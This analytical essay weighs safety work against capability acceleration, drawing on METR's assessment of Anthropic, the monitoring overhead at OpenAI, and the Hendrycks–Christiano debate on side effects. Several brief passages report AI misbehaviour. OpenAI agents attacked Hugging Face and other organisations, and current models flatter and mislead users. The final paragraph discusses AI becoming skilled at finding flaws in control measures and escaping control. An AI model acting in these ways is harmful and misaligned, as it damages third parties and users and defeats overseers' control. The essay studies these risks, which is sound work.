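There is now more evidence that capability feeds on itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to three times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI doing research on AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't show that leaders pull away from their rivals, who may be speeding up for the same reason.

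Caution has drawbacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

If a developer's progress is proportional to the compute left over after safety measures, a 20% overhead reduces its speed to five sixths. If progress also compounds, a careful developer doubles its capability five times in the time a reckless one doubles it six times, and ends up half as capable. A detector like Anthropic's latest probably adds about 1% to the compute needed to run a model. If it added as little in training, the careful developer would reach 96% of the other's level over the same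 period. Reducing the compute that safety measures need therefore weakens the argument, even without regulation.

Developers can also benefit from being careful. Anthropic has made safety central to its reputation, and its revenue has grown faster than OpenAI's. This focus has also hurt the company. After a dispute with the US Department of Defense, the government designated it a supply chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products. Revenue is only an indirect sign of technical progress, but there is no sign in Todd's figures that caution has made Anthropic fall behind.

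The premise about catastrophe is plausible for two developers with equally capable systems. It is less clear when the careful developer has the stronger system, because that developer may be the first to meet a danger nobody knows how to test for. Written standards don't guarantee careful practice either. TechSpot reports that OpenAI had published a safety framework years before its agents attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

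Uneven adoption is a problem where safety measures are voluntary. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* warned that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Even so, one reckless competitor could lead a more careful company to relax its standards.

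But adoption is no longer entirely voluntary. OpenAI has published a document matching its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman also raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI has since promised to advocate for global standards on when development should slow or stop.

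The argument is therefore strongest for expensive techniques that only some developers adopt. Even then, the reckless developer's system is no stronger than it would otherwise have been. It takes the lead only because other developers have slowed down, so the frontier advances more slowly unless the new leader attracts money and staff that would have gone to its competitors.

### Evidence that rivals could use

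Safety work can also reveal how a company builds its models. Anthropic gave METR, an outside organisation, access to internal data to judge how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details might speed up its competitors' work.

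An assessment of this kind contains no technique for improving a model. But convincing evidence that research has sped up may have to include details of how, such as which tasks the company has handed over to its models and how well the models do them. A rival could copy the company's use of its models and ignore METR's conclusions about risk.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and declined to give the committee the redacted material. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

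The redactions don't prove that the evidence would have helped competitors much. White also called the information highly commercially sensitive, so Anthropic had reason to withhold it even if it would have saved a rival only a few weeks. Researchers bound to secrecy could estimate how much it would help a rival by planning that rival's next year of work, with half of them using the public assessment and half using the full one. If outside experts judged the two sets of plans equally good, Anthropic could publish more at little risk.

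Redaction cannot remove everything useful, because the conclusion itself is informative. A competitor that was unsure whether to let AI do more of its research now has an independent estimate that the approach works.

### Should researchers keep to work without side effects?

Hendrycks and Christiano argued about this online soon after ChatGPT appeared. Hendrycks wanted safety researchers to adopt an explicit, measurable aim of not raising general capability. He agreed that the balance between safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but thought that people make poor decisions when they judge it case by case. They face uncertainty, competition and large incentives to build stronger models, and they can easily persuade themselves that a profitable project is also good for safety.

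He thought researchers had plenty to do under this rule, including work on anomaly detection and hidden behaviours that attackers plant in models. If resistance to adversarial inputs ever became the best way to improve image recognition, he expected capability researchers to take it up quickly, and he thought safety researchers should then move to something else. He also wanted to separate honesty, meaning that a model reports what it believes, from accuracy, meaning that its beliefs are true, so that work on honesty could leave accuracy to others.

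Christiano replied that the rule would make researchers give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He argued that companies keep AI out of many products because it is unreliable and confidently states falsehoods, so even the work Hendrycks recommended would make AI more valuable if it succeeded. Hendrycks answered that commercial value differs from general capability. Both points can be right, since a model that admits what it doesn't know may sell better without being more capable.

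Christiano also objected to treating zero side effects as a goal. He preferred to value a project at

safety progress − *X* × acceleration of capability

where *X* is the harm of a unit of acceleration. A project with ten units of safety progress and one of acceleration is worth 10 − *X*, so it beats a project with one unit of safety progress and no acceleration whenever *X* is below 9. He thought it more important that companies avoid deliberately creating hype, and pointed out that Anthropic had trained a similar chatbot before ChatGPT and used it quietly for research.

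One of Hendrycks's examples has become weaker over time. He could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability. Another participant pointed to the H3 design, which drew on the work on induction heads. Later designs in that line became part of Kimi K3.

### Putting numbers on the side effects

One forum comment tried to settle the matter with an estimate based on three quantities:

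- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, between 1% and 10%.
- *B* is how much safety researchers accelerate capability, compared with what they would achieve by working on it directly. The comment's guess is 10%.
- *C* is the harm of accelerating capability by a month, divided by the benefit of accelerating safety by a month. The guess is 10.

In one month, safety researchers advance safety by a month. If all AI researchers together advance capability by a month, the side effects of safety work add about *A* × *B* months to it. Multiplying by *C* gives the harm as a share of the benefit:

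harm / benefit = *A* × *B* × *C*

The result is 1% (0.01 × 0.1 × 10) if *A* is 1%, and 10% if *A* is 10%. The commenter's final estimate was closer to 1%, because better chips and experience with products also contribute to progress toward powerful AI, so research accounts for less than a third of it.

The commenter compared this harm with the progress that would be lost by avoiding it. If researchers gave up 30% of safety topics to avoid side effects, the commenter argued, they would lose more than 30% of their progress, because they would crowd into the remaining topics and get in each other's way. The commenter guessed that the loss would be at least two to four times as large as from cutting all safety work by 30%. Even at twice as large, researchers would lose 60% of their progress to avoid a harm equal to at most 10% of it.

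Since the formula is a product, doubling any of the three quantities doubles the result. *B* matters most because people disagree about it most. The commenter thought that many people in AI safety would put it at about 100%, or at ten times that for good alignment work. With *C* still at 10, the harm as a share of the benefit would be:

| Safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers | *B* = 10% | *B* = 100% | *B* = 1,000% |
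|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

*C* may also have risen. The commenter expected it to grow as the wider world began to prepare for powerful AI, because a month of delay is worth more when governments are using the time to prepare. A parliamentary committee is now questioning Anthropic about the speed of its research, so a value of 10 could be too low.

The same formula can help someone choose a single project. If *b* is that project's side effect, measured in the same way as *B*, the project does more harm than good when *b* exceeds 1 / (*A* × *C*). With *A* at 10% and *C* at 10, this limit is 1, so the project would have to advance capability more than the same people could have if they had tried to. With *A* at 1%, it would have to advance capability more than ten times as much as they could have. Most projects probably fall far below either limit,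 but a few could exceed one even if the average side effect is 10%, and RLHF is a plausible candidate.

Working only on techniques with no technical use for capability lowers *b* but doesn't make it zero, because such work can still lead to earlier releases and higher sales, which also speed up capability. Hendrycks accepted that people are more likely to deploy systems they consider safe. But he thought this effect was very small compared with the effect of capability research, and warned against giving up safety work because of it. Anyone who gave it up for that reason would also have to stop discussing the dangers of AI, since that draws attention and investment to the field too.

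### Making AI better at alignment research

By 2026, the debate had shifted to work that deliberately improves AI. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argued for making AI systems better at alignment research and messy conceptual questions, so that people could hand safety research over to them while they were still relatively weak and therefore less dangerous. Wei Dai suggested improving AI's strategic competence, which might help people arrange a pause in AI development.

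A critic on LessWrong objected that muddled reasoning also holds back capability research, so fixing it would speed that research up too. That would leave less time for work that better AI can't speed up much, such as persuading legislators or developing ways to verify how companies use computing power. The critic also doubted that a lack of skill was the main obstacle to handing alignment research over to AI, because people would need to trust the AI, and current models still flatter and mislead users.

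One defender of such work replied that AI companies already train their models intensively to do AI research, so a few outsiders would add little to general abilities.

The defender also expected little transfer from philosophy to AI research, and said a model can fail at philosophy without lacking any general skill. Older Claude models sometimes wrote nonsense such as "because 0>1, it's better to take action A" when working on decision theory, but the defender did not recall such errors in other subjects. A few training examples might teach a model to apply the mathematics it already knows to these questions, without improving its mathematics.

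The critic saw a contradiction in claiming that this research is easy, that it overlaps with capability research, and that companies have already found all the easy improvements. But the claims are compatible if the easy improvements are in the part that doesn't overlap. For example, companies may have worked hard on programming but neglected moral philosophy because few customers pay for it.

The argument that companies already have something similar is weaker for new techniques than for new training examples, since companies can't already have a method that nobody has thought of. The defender preferred projects such as recording philosophers' discussions to use as training data. Methods that help only where nobody can check the answers might also be fairly safe to develop. In mathematics, developers can reward correct answers directly, so they have less use for a method that relies on another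 AI model's opinion.

The defender was more worried about abilities that companies are not trying to improve. An AI trained to help with safety research might become much better at finding flaws in measures for controlling AI. Few commercial tasks require this skill, so outsiders could greatly improve it. It would also be especially useful to a system trying to escape control.
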